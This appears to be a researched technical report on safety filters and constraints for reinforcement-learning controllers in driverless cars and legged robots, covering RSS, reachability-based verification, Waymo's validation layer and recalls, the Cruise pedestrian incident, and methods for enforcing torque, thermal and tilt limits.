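When the gap falls below the minimum, the car may take up to its response time to react, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stopped, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. With several road users nearby, the filter calculates the maximum allowed acceleration for each one separately and applies the lowest, which keeps the calculation quick even in heavy traffic.

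The proof holds only if the van brakes no harder than B. If the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A car that keeps exactly the 40.4-metre gap then hits the van at about 6 m/s (23 km/h) if it accelerates during its half-second response time. If it holds its speed during that time, it stops about 40 centimetres short.

A higher B covers more emergencies, but at the extreme the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say rules out a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. Mobileye has used RSS in its test fleet.

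### Every place another road user could be

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe a more general check developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The slippery-road system described earlier used reachability to find the states its own car could escape from. Pek and Althoff also apply reachability to other road users.

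For each road user, the software calculates the whole region they could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds, given the traffic rules and limits on speed and acceleration. These regions grow quickly. Under the acceleration limit used for pedestrians, someone standing still could move up to 0.3 metres in one second and 2.7 metres in three. The policy's trajectory will therefore often enter one of these regions a few seconds ahead, even when nothing is wrong, and a filter that rejected every such trajectory would leave the car with almost none to follow.

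So the filter keeps the safe part of the policy's trajectory. It finds the last moment at which the car could still brake or swerve clear of every region. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory to a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may drive only the combination of the two, with the policy's part first. It normally doesn't reach the fail-safe part, because the filter approves a new combination before then. If the filter can't approve a new one, the car follows the old one to its end.

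This also gives a proof by induction that the car always has a verified plan. The car starts at a standstill and moves off only with a verified plan, and from then on it either gets a new one or still has the last one. Pek and Althoff chose not to use machine learning for the fail-safe trajectories because that part has to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit. The policy's own plan can come from any source. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, applies a similar check to a language model's driving decisions.

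*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls its guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, but their own method mostly assumes that other people obey the law, although its predictions can adjust to an individual who is seen breaking it. The method also assumes that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

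The evidence from real cars is good for a method of this kind. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested an early version in drives at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Pek and Althoff later ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave the car a deliberately unsafe planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and placed a foam car in its lane. The planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle. The filter let it drive for seven seconds, then braked and stopped the car directly in front of the foam car.

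In another experiment, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian walked into the road, and the BMW moved into the next lane and stopped there. Each check took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three tests, and the car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. But the experiments were staged. The vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's software, the pedestrian was made of foam, and the researchers timed the pedestrian's step so braking alone would not be enough.

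### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless taxis use a separate check. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a Waymo post from August 2026, describes a separate onboard system that checks every trajectory the Waymo Driver proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the system acts as a "hard backstop".

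The layer itself uses learning. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says its techniques include RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Pek and Althoff made the opposite choice for their fail-safe planner. Waymo may have good reasons to use learning, because a short formula can test a following distance but not whether a car has misjudged a confusing junction. But a learned check can make mistakes that a formula can't, and some may occur in the same unusual situations that confuse the policy.

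It is unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo said in its December 2025 post that its shared model represents objects and road layout explicitly, alongside features that only the network can interpret, and that this makes safety checks possible during the drive. The part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, an object that the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check.

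Waymo does not disclose the numerical limits, how often the layer intervenes, what the car does after a rejection, or how often the learned parts are wrong. The post also doesn't compare the car's performance with and without the layer. In December 2025 Waymo reported more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that result is for the whole system.

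Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued for the layer in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry also favour the company with the longest head start.

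### Correcting the plan instead of replacing it

A fail-safe stop discards the policy's plan, even if a small change would have made it safe. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) try to make that small change. They leave the original policy as it is and train a second network to correct its plans, but only in situations where a correction can help.

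The method defines two sets of states that a car can be in. The feasible set contains the states from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains the states from which the original policy would eventually fail, but a corrected policy could return the car to the feasible set before anything went wrong. A car pushed towards the kerb by a swerving van might be in the recoverable set. If no correction could bring the car back in time, its state belongs to neither set.

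The corrected action in state s is

π(s) + g(s) × δ(s)

where π is the original policy, δ is the learned correction and g is a gate, which is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set. With the gate at 0, the car does exactly what the original policy would have done.

Guan and Li estimate both sets with neural networks. They run the original policy in simulation and label every state in a run as safe if the car neither crashed nor left the drivable area. If it did either, they label all the states up to that point as unsafe. One network learns to predict these labels. Another scores how quickly the corrected policy can return to the feasible set, and the score shrinks by 1% for each step it takes. A return in 10 steps scores about 0.90, one in 100 steps about 0.37, and a failure on the way scores zero. PPO then trains the correction to raise this score. On the road, the gate would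 open when the safety estimate fell below 0.3 and the recovery score was at least 0.1, and close once the safety estimate rose above 0.9.

In one test scene from the nuPlan simulator, the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle pulled out from the side. The original policy braked harder, and the two collided. The corrected policy sped up in three short bursts, none longer than 0.9 seconds, and got past with about half a metre to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two bursts, the car crashed. A filter that can only brake could not have avoided the collision this way. But the correction learns only to return the car to the feasible set, whose definition covers collisions and leaving the road but not red lights.

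Guan and Li then tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction prevented 117 of these failures, the 48% cut in safety incidents that they report. It also caused failures in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely, so the total fell from 244 to 140, a net cut of 43%.

Retraining the whole policy with ordinary RL on the same data repaired almost as many scenarios, 111, but broke 593 that had been safe, leaving 726 failures. The comparison somewhat overstates the correction's advantage, because the training data consisted only of scenarios that the original policy had failed, and a network trained only on those can easily forget how to drive normally. Still, it shows the advantage of a gate that doesn't change good driving.

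The paper also proves that the corrected car stays safe, but under strong assumptions. The same action in the same state must always lead to the same next state, apart from disturbances, and every disturbance must leave the car in one of the two sets. The proof also requires exact sets, whereas the working system uses estimates from simulated runs of limited length. If these conditions had all held in the test, none of the 1,464 safe scenarios would have turned unsafe. The method is still a proposal.

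### Do worst-case checks make cars freeze?

The main objection to safety filters is that a car that prepares for every possible hazard would hardly move. It would wait forever at a junction because someone might pull out, or brake for hazards that never appear. Supporters of formal checks take this objection seriously. Krasowski warns that if the definition of safety is too loose, the only action a filter can verify at an urban intersection may be standing still. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, describes the braking that RSS requires as "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel use.

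Human drivers make this harder. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers in Waymo's public recordings kept to a safe-distance rule, using more than 14 million data points. Just over half kept to it strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. A car that always keeps the full distance therefore leaves more room than many drivers do, and if someone cuts into that space, the car has to brake to restore the gap.

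The best evidence on needless braking comes from Pek and Althoff, who recorded four drives in a BMW on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. They afterwards ran their filter on the recordings as if the human's driving were the policy's plan. In the drive with the most interventions, the filter made 6,157 checks and would have intervened at 101 of them, or 1.64%. They reviewed each intervention and judged 47 justified, 26 of them because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, and the other 54 needless. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

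If that drive took the average 23 minutes, the needless interventions add up to roughly 12 seconds, so the filter did not come close to freezing the car. But 18 of the 47 justified interventions came from high uncertainty about the surroundings, and a passenger might call some of those needless too. The filter never used the brakes on these drives, so the study cannot show how drivers behind the car would have reacted to braking. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* reports no loss of driving performance in simulations of everyday traffic, but that is the developers' own summary.

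A computer also reacts faster than a person, so it can follow more closely at the same level of safety. In the RSS example, a response time of 1.5 seconds would require a gap of 73 metres instead of 40. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, examined the cut-in problem using recordings of thousands of vehicles on American roads. They treated each vehicle as an automated car that drove exactly as the human had, but with a much shorter reaction time.

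Filters can also intervene more gently. When a plan fails the safety check, the planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) shifts the planned acceleration step by step towards the fail-safe trajectory until the result passes, rather than going straight to an emergency stop. A gentle fail-safe stop is less unpleasant than a hard one, but it needs more room, so the car has to begin one more often.

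Another remedy is to replace pessimistic assumptions with measurements. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for a train whose brakes may be weaker than their specification. The filter starts with a cautious estimate of the available braking, refines it by comparing commanded acceleration with measured acceleration, and permits later braking as the estimate improves. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. For a car, the table above suggests that raising the assumed braking from 4 m/s² to 6 would cut the minimum gap from 40 metres to 22.

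Guan and Li avoid most needless interventions by considering what the policy would probably do next, instead of everything that other road users could do. In scenarios that the original policy handled safely, their gate was open 1.19% of the time. But a mistaken estimate can leave the gate closed when an intervention is needed.

On this evidence, worst-case checks sometimes make cars brake needlessly, but the claim that they make cars freeze is too strong. Of the 54 needless interventions near Munich, 33 happened because the software did not account for right of way, so it allowed for oncoming cars turning across the BMW's path. Adding right-of-way rules would prevent these interventions, but the safety guarantee would then depend on oncoming drivers giving way.

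## Which failures have driverless taxis had despite these safeguards?

Waymo recalled its driving software at least five times between December 2025 and November 2026, mostly because its taxis had broken traffic rules or driven where they shouldn't. By the company's own figures, the taxis crash far less often than human drivers.

### The crash record

By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company claimed one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers have, in addition to the tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes already mentioned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which also covers the latest failures, gives the company's newer figure of 95% fewer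 serious crashes.

Waymo gave no method or margin of error in its December post. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, had described a method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* earlier in 2025. They compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. The driverless rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Outsiders can check the crash counts, because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

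In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re provided a partial check using liability claims instead of crash reports. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent, but an insurer has its own reasons to count claims correctly.

This is good evidence that the cars crash less in the places and conditions the studies cover. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after both studies' data end. Crash counts also leave out illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus while a child is crossing.

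### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for these buses but then drove on too early.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo attributed the failure to a software release in August 2025. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterward, it sometimes wrongly predicted that the waiting taxi was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the taxi to clear the path.

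The software already had a rule to stop for the bus, and the car often began to follow it. But another rule could override the stop, and a bad prediction triggered that override. In safe RL terms, the software could trade the stop against another goal, although the law treats stopping as a hard constraint. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped for the bus priority over the other rule.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It also pointed out that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. That is some comfort, but a safety filter that checks only for collisions would still classify passing the bus as safe when no child is visible, even though the rule exists because a child may step out from behind the bus.

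The fix doesn't seem to have solved the whole problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was still in the road. Five of the Austin cases came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem, according to The Robot Report.

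Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but this is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the count also covers a period after the fix. Without the total number of incidents and the miles driven in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A later update may have worked, but schools also close for the summer, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation.

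The override may never have been the only cause. According to the recall filing, Waymo's engineers found it while looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had also passed them before the August release.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in Phoenix in April 2026. In six events, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

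In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, not recognising the construction zone, or both. Better priorities would help a car that steers between cones to get away from a fast-approaching lorry, because it has judged the risks badly, but they would not help a car that doesn't register the closure.

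Waymo's remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures, and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

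The recall documents that Rivers cites list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A day later a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

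California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's permit on 11 November to bar them from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. But construction zones have people on foot where cars normally travel at full speed, so a regulator has good reason to act before a collision happens.

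The ban is a stronger safety constraint than the June software update. It keeps the car off freeways, so it works even when the car misreads every cone, but it also means offering no freeway service.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals. Press reports differ on how many vehicles the recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, which includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record, a register of incidents, cites a report that gives 3,871. That number probably comes from the July construction-zone filing, which had the same figure but covered only the fifth generation, so 4,488 fits the November recalls better.

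| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Finished 17 November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Finished 29 June 2026; more closed-lane incidents followed |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | In development; cars kept off freeways |
| Police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Finished 6 November 2026 |

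### Losing sight of a police officer

The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

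In this case, the car's software seems to have included the rule and read the signal correctly, but it apparently had no way to keep following an order after losing sight of the person who gave it. A human driver assumes that "stop" still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. A policy that acts only on the present state will keep the car stopped only if its designers include the earlier order in that state. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Waymo's software dropped the order or wrongly treated it as over.

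In another recall, a Waymo that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing is often a sensible response to uncertainty, but slowing alone would not keep the car out of the water.

In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. This case can't yet be sorted in this way because NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, records one injury but gives no cause.

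### When pulling over does the harm

The worst known failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

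The car was following a rule to pull over, which makes sense after most collisions. A stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's fire department had been complaining about driverless cars that did that. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it told NHTSA that in this case its collision-detection system had wrongly classified the impact as one to the side of the car, which called for pulling over. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera had a view of the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not identify them as a person or keep track of them.

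Both the reading of the scene and the choice of fallback were therefore at fault. The misreading mattered so much because it determined the fallback. Suppose that dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath or caught on it is below one in 1,000. Just after it hits a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is unless there is good evidence that the chance is that low. Cruise's recall made its cars remain stationary after certain collisions.

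A formal check such as Pek and Althoff's might not have helped, because it assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle in view. A car can follow a path to the kerb that is clear of every detected road user and still seriously harm someone the software has lost track of.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

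### Did reinforcement learning cause any of this?

No public evidence links any of these failures to RL. Waymo trains its Driver with RL, so a badly weighted reward could in principle teach a car to give too high a priority to not blocking a bus. But Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones don't mention RL. The nearest thing to a training-related cause in them is the changed method for predicting other road users, and Waymo doesn't explain in the school-bus filing how it built that method.

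No public evidence shows what part the validation layer played in these cases either. Waymo said in August 2026 that the layer checks every planned path against traffic laws, and passing a school bus with its stop arm out breaks one. The layer may have lacked that rule in 2025. It may also have had the rule but relied on the same wrong prediction as the planner, or Waymo may have let the car override it. Each would need a different repair, and only Waymo's onboard records could show which one applies. NHTSA's school-bus query may reveal some of this, since it is meant to find what caused the incidents after the fix.

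## How are walking robots trained within physical limits?

A walking policy can damage its own robot even when there is nothing to hit. It sends commands to a dozen or more motors, typically 50 or 100 times a second, and a reward for speed alone doesn't penalize commands that damage them.

### What breaks

A motor's heat grows with the square of its torque, so joints under heavy load can overheat. Legs that swing too far hit their mechanical stops or each other. A hard landing jolts the leg and its gears, and a fall can damage the motors too. To prevent these failures, engineers set limits on quantities that the robot can measure or the simulator can calculate. The examples below come from three four-legged research robots: Solo-12 in *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), Raibo in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), and Minitaur in *Learning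 to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

| Limit on | Failure it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Damaged or overheated motors | 3 newton-metres (Solo-12) |
| Joint speed | Motors running beyond their rating | Motor specification (Raibo) |
| Joint angle | Legs hitting their stops or each other | Permitted range for each joint (Raibo) |
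| Foot contact force | Hard landings | 50 newtons (Solo-12) |
| Body tilt | Falls | 15° forwards or back, 30° sideways (Minitaur) |

Engineers can enforce some of these limits directly, but the policy has to learn to respect the others. A simulator can cap the torque but not the force on a foot, as *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out. For a robot that walks and jumps in low gravity, *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces joint-angle limits in simulation and again on the real machine, through a safety filter.

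### Constraints in place of penalties

The usual way to train walking robots is to add a penalty to the reward for each kind of failure. Kim and colleagues count as many as 14 reward terms in earlier work, and report that tuning them often takes several months. They kept three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the robot's trunk touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slip.

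These constraints limit expected cost, so they allow some violations. For joint torque, the cost at each step is the share of joints over their limit, and its average must stay below 0.025. On a robot with 12 joints, one joint could be over its limit almost 30% of the time without breaking the constraint, if the other 11 never were.

Kim and colleagues enforce the constraints with a logarithmic barrier instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Each update maximises

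J + (1/t) × [ log(d₁ − C₁) + … + log(d₁₁ − C₁₁) ]

where J is the expected total reward, Cₖ is the expected total of cost k, dₖ is its limit, and t, set to 100, controls how sharply the barrier rises. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Halving the remaining gap doubles the push away from the limit, so the policy feels the constraint before it breaks it. A Lagrange multiplier rises only afterwards.

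The logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained policy exceeds most of its limits. The method therefore uses a temporary limit, which is the larger of the real limit and the current cost plus 2% of the real limit. If the real limit is 0.025 and the current cost is 0.100, the temporary limit is 0.1005. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the temporary limit falls too, until it reaches 0.025.

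In simulation, this method trained seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms, including the two-legged Atlas, and all of them met their constraints. Two of them, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors on real slopes, stairs and loose planks.

### Taking away future reward

Constraints as terminations (CaT) needs only a few extra lines of code in PPO. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, training treats the episode as if it might end there, with probability

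δ = the largest, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Here vᵢ is the size of the violation, mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. Suppose a knee applies 3.3 newton-metres against a limit of 3, mᵢ is 0.6, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125. The robot keeps moving, but training multiplies its reward from that step onwards by 0.875, which on average has the same effect as ending the episode with probability 0.125. If the knee stays this far over the limit for ten steps, a fifth of a second on Solo-12, later rewards count for only 26% of their original value. Rewards must never be negative, or the policy could gain by ending the episode early.

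The gradual scale is essential because an untrained robot breaks some limit at almost every step. If every violation ended the episode, the robot would never receive any reward to learn from. The robot learned nothing when Chane-Sane and colleagues tried ending the episode at every violation, or when they set p to 1 for all constraints. They reserve p = 1 for body collisions and foot forces, and raise p for the other constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

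On flat ground in simulation, the CaT policy exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time. Another constrained method, rebuilt from earlier papers for comparison, exceeded it 8% of the time and earned 13% less reward.

### Do the limits survive the move to a real robot?

Both teams varied friction, sensor noise and other properties during training to narrow the simulation gap. Their measurements show little sign that the torque and joint limits fail on the other side of it:

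| Time over the limit | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Raibo, joint angle (average per joint) | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Raibo, joint speed (average per joint) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Raibo, torque (average per joint) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Solo-12, torque (any joint) | 0.5%, flat ground | 0.5%, obstacle course |

The terrain differed between the two columns, and the Raibo data cover about 25 minutes. Raibo had the sensors to check only three of the 11 constraints. The two robots' figures aren't directly comparable either. Raibo's 0.2% is a figure per joint. If its 12 joints never exceeded their torque limits at the same moment, some joint was over the limit 2.4% of the time.

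Even a robot that exceeds a limit 0.5% of the time does so for 18 seconds an hour. That may be acceptable for a torque limit set with a safety margin, but not if exceeding a force limit once would break a leg.

The Solo-12 results also show that enforcing a limit can reduce performance. The robot's policy got past the obstacles in 79% of attempts overall, but in only 43% on stairs taken sideways, which it often did not attempt to climb. A second version, trained with following the commanded speed as an additional constraint, climbed the same stairs in 85% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit there 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the first. In both cases, the robot relied on external cameras to track its position on a known course and did not perceive the obstacles itself.

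### Heat builds up too slowly to learn from

A robot can stay within its torque limits at every step and still overheat. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, carry 5 kilograms while walking at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary learned policy, one motor reached the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C after 19 minutes.

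Training on the temperature itself works badly because an episode lasts only seconds. An extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. The team therefore built a thermal model of the robot that calculates, from the last second or so of walking, the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking that way. The reward then includes a penalty on

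( (x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12 )^(1/20)

where x is 0 for a motor heading for 40 °C or less and 1 for one heading for 80 °C. The high power makes the hottest motor dominate. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the others for 40 °C, the result is 0.88, while 12 motors heading for 60 °C score 0.5. A plain average would give 0.08 and 0.5, and so prefer the gait that burns out one motor.

With this penalty, the Go2 walked for 174 minutes until its battery ran out, in a warmer room than the ordinary policy had. Its hottest motor was still 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, had used measured temperatures as an input and in the reward, which extended a smaller robot's walk from about 7 minutes to more than 27. But *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal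 Locomotion Performance* (2026) warns that heavy temperature penalties tend to make a robot cautious even when its motors are cool.

Ségas and colleagues set no formal limit on temperature. Their result suggests that choosing the right quantity to measure can matter more than whether to constrain or penalize it.

### Do constraints save tuning?

Kim and colleagues tested this claim on a simple trotting task. Starting from the same controller, they needed nine rounds of adjustment with penalties and three with constraints, one per constraint. The constrained robot also slipped less and scored better on speed. But the same engineers worked on both versions, knew which one they hoped would do better, and chose limits that worked the first time.

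Their transfer test is more convincing. They tuned a reward with 12 terms for Raibo and reused it on ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy, with only an automatic adjustment for mass, and ANYmal C walked poorly. The constrained version transferred without trouble, because a limit like "no more than the rated torque" means the same thing on both robots, while the size of a penalty depends on the machine. The constrained version still needed some reward tuning. On Raibo, it followed speed commands less accurately than the penalty version until the team changed the shape of the speed reward and its coefficients.

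According to Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, constraint settings that work on four-legged robots often make a humanoid overcautious or prevent it from learning at all. They adapted CaT for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Their version, DeCap, sets much tighter limits on the arms than on the legs and starts to reduce future reward when the robot reaches 70% of a limit. *ECO* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to constrain a humanoid's energy use and gait symmetry.

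The table gives the share of simulated time steps in which at least one joint was over the limit, and the reward for following speed commands.

| Method | Acceleration, arms | Acceleration, legs | Change in command, arms | Change in command, legs | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness penalty | 7.90% | 5.10% | 6.20% | 6.80% | 39.0 |
| Stronger smoothness penalties | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% | 36.0 |
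| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.15% | 1.22% | 32.0 |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.43% | 0.25% | 34.2 |
| DeCap | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 35.0 |

Well-chosen penalties did about as well as CaT on the legs and better on the arms, and they earned more reward than any of the constrained methods. The arm comparison is unfair to CaT because it trained with the looser leg limits for the whole body.

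DeCap looked better on the real G1, where it more than halved the arms' average acceleration compared with the stronger penalties. When the robot carried 1.2 kilograms in one hand, an operator had to step in to keep it stable under the other policies, but not under DeCap. Much of the gain seems to come from treating arms and legs separately. In simulation, separate limits alone roughly halved the rate at which CaT's arm commands changed. Panchal and colleagues didn't try separate penalties for arms and legs, which might have had the same effect.

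DeCap has its own settings to tune. Training collapsed when it began to act at 50% of a limit instead of 70%. Its designers chose the limits by hand from recordings of an existing controller, and say other hardware may need new limits. Constraints save the most work when a team moves a method between similar robots, but a good set of penalties can match them for a single robot.

### Learning on the robot itself

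Some surfaces are hard to simulate, so Ha and colleagues at Google trained a real Minitaur from scratch on a flat floor, a foam mattress and doormats full of crevices. A Lagrange multiplier enforced the limits on the robot's tilt. On the flat floor, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in an hour and a half, and two of three runs needed no human help. This was largely because a schedule sent the robot back towards the middle of the floor and a hand-designed routine helped it stand up.

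In a simulated comparison, the constraint reduced the number of falls during training from over 100 to about 40. The best fixed penalty did even better, but searching for it on a real robot would take extra training runs and cause more falls. Ha and colleagues saw an advantage in the multiplier because it worked reasonably well the first time.

Another Google project tried to prevent the falls themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a recovery policy takes control when the robot is close to falling. For the Unitree A1, "close to falling" meant a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than 15°, or moving or rolling sideways too fast. On the real robot, recovery lasted one second. The learning policy lost one point of reward for each recovery step, which taught it to avoid situations that trigger recovery.

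The A1 robot didn't fall in 45 minutes of learning an efficient gait or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs, but the recovery policy was in control for most of that time. In simulation, stricter triggers that halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate reduced falls from 335 to 275, but also cut the reward by more than half.

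The recovery policy can also fail. On the real robot, Yang and colleagues got better results from a conventional controller than from a learned recovery policy, possibly because the controller had fewer settings that could go wrong in the move from simulation.

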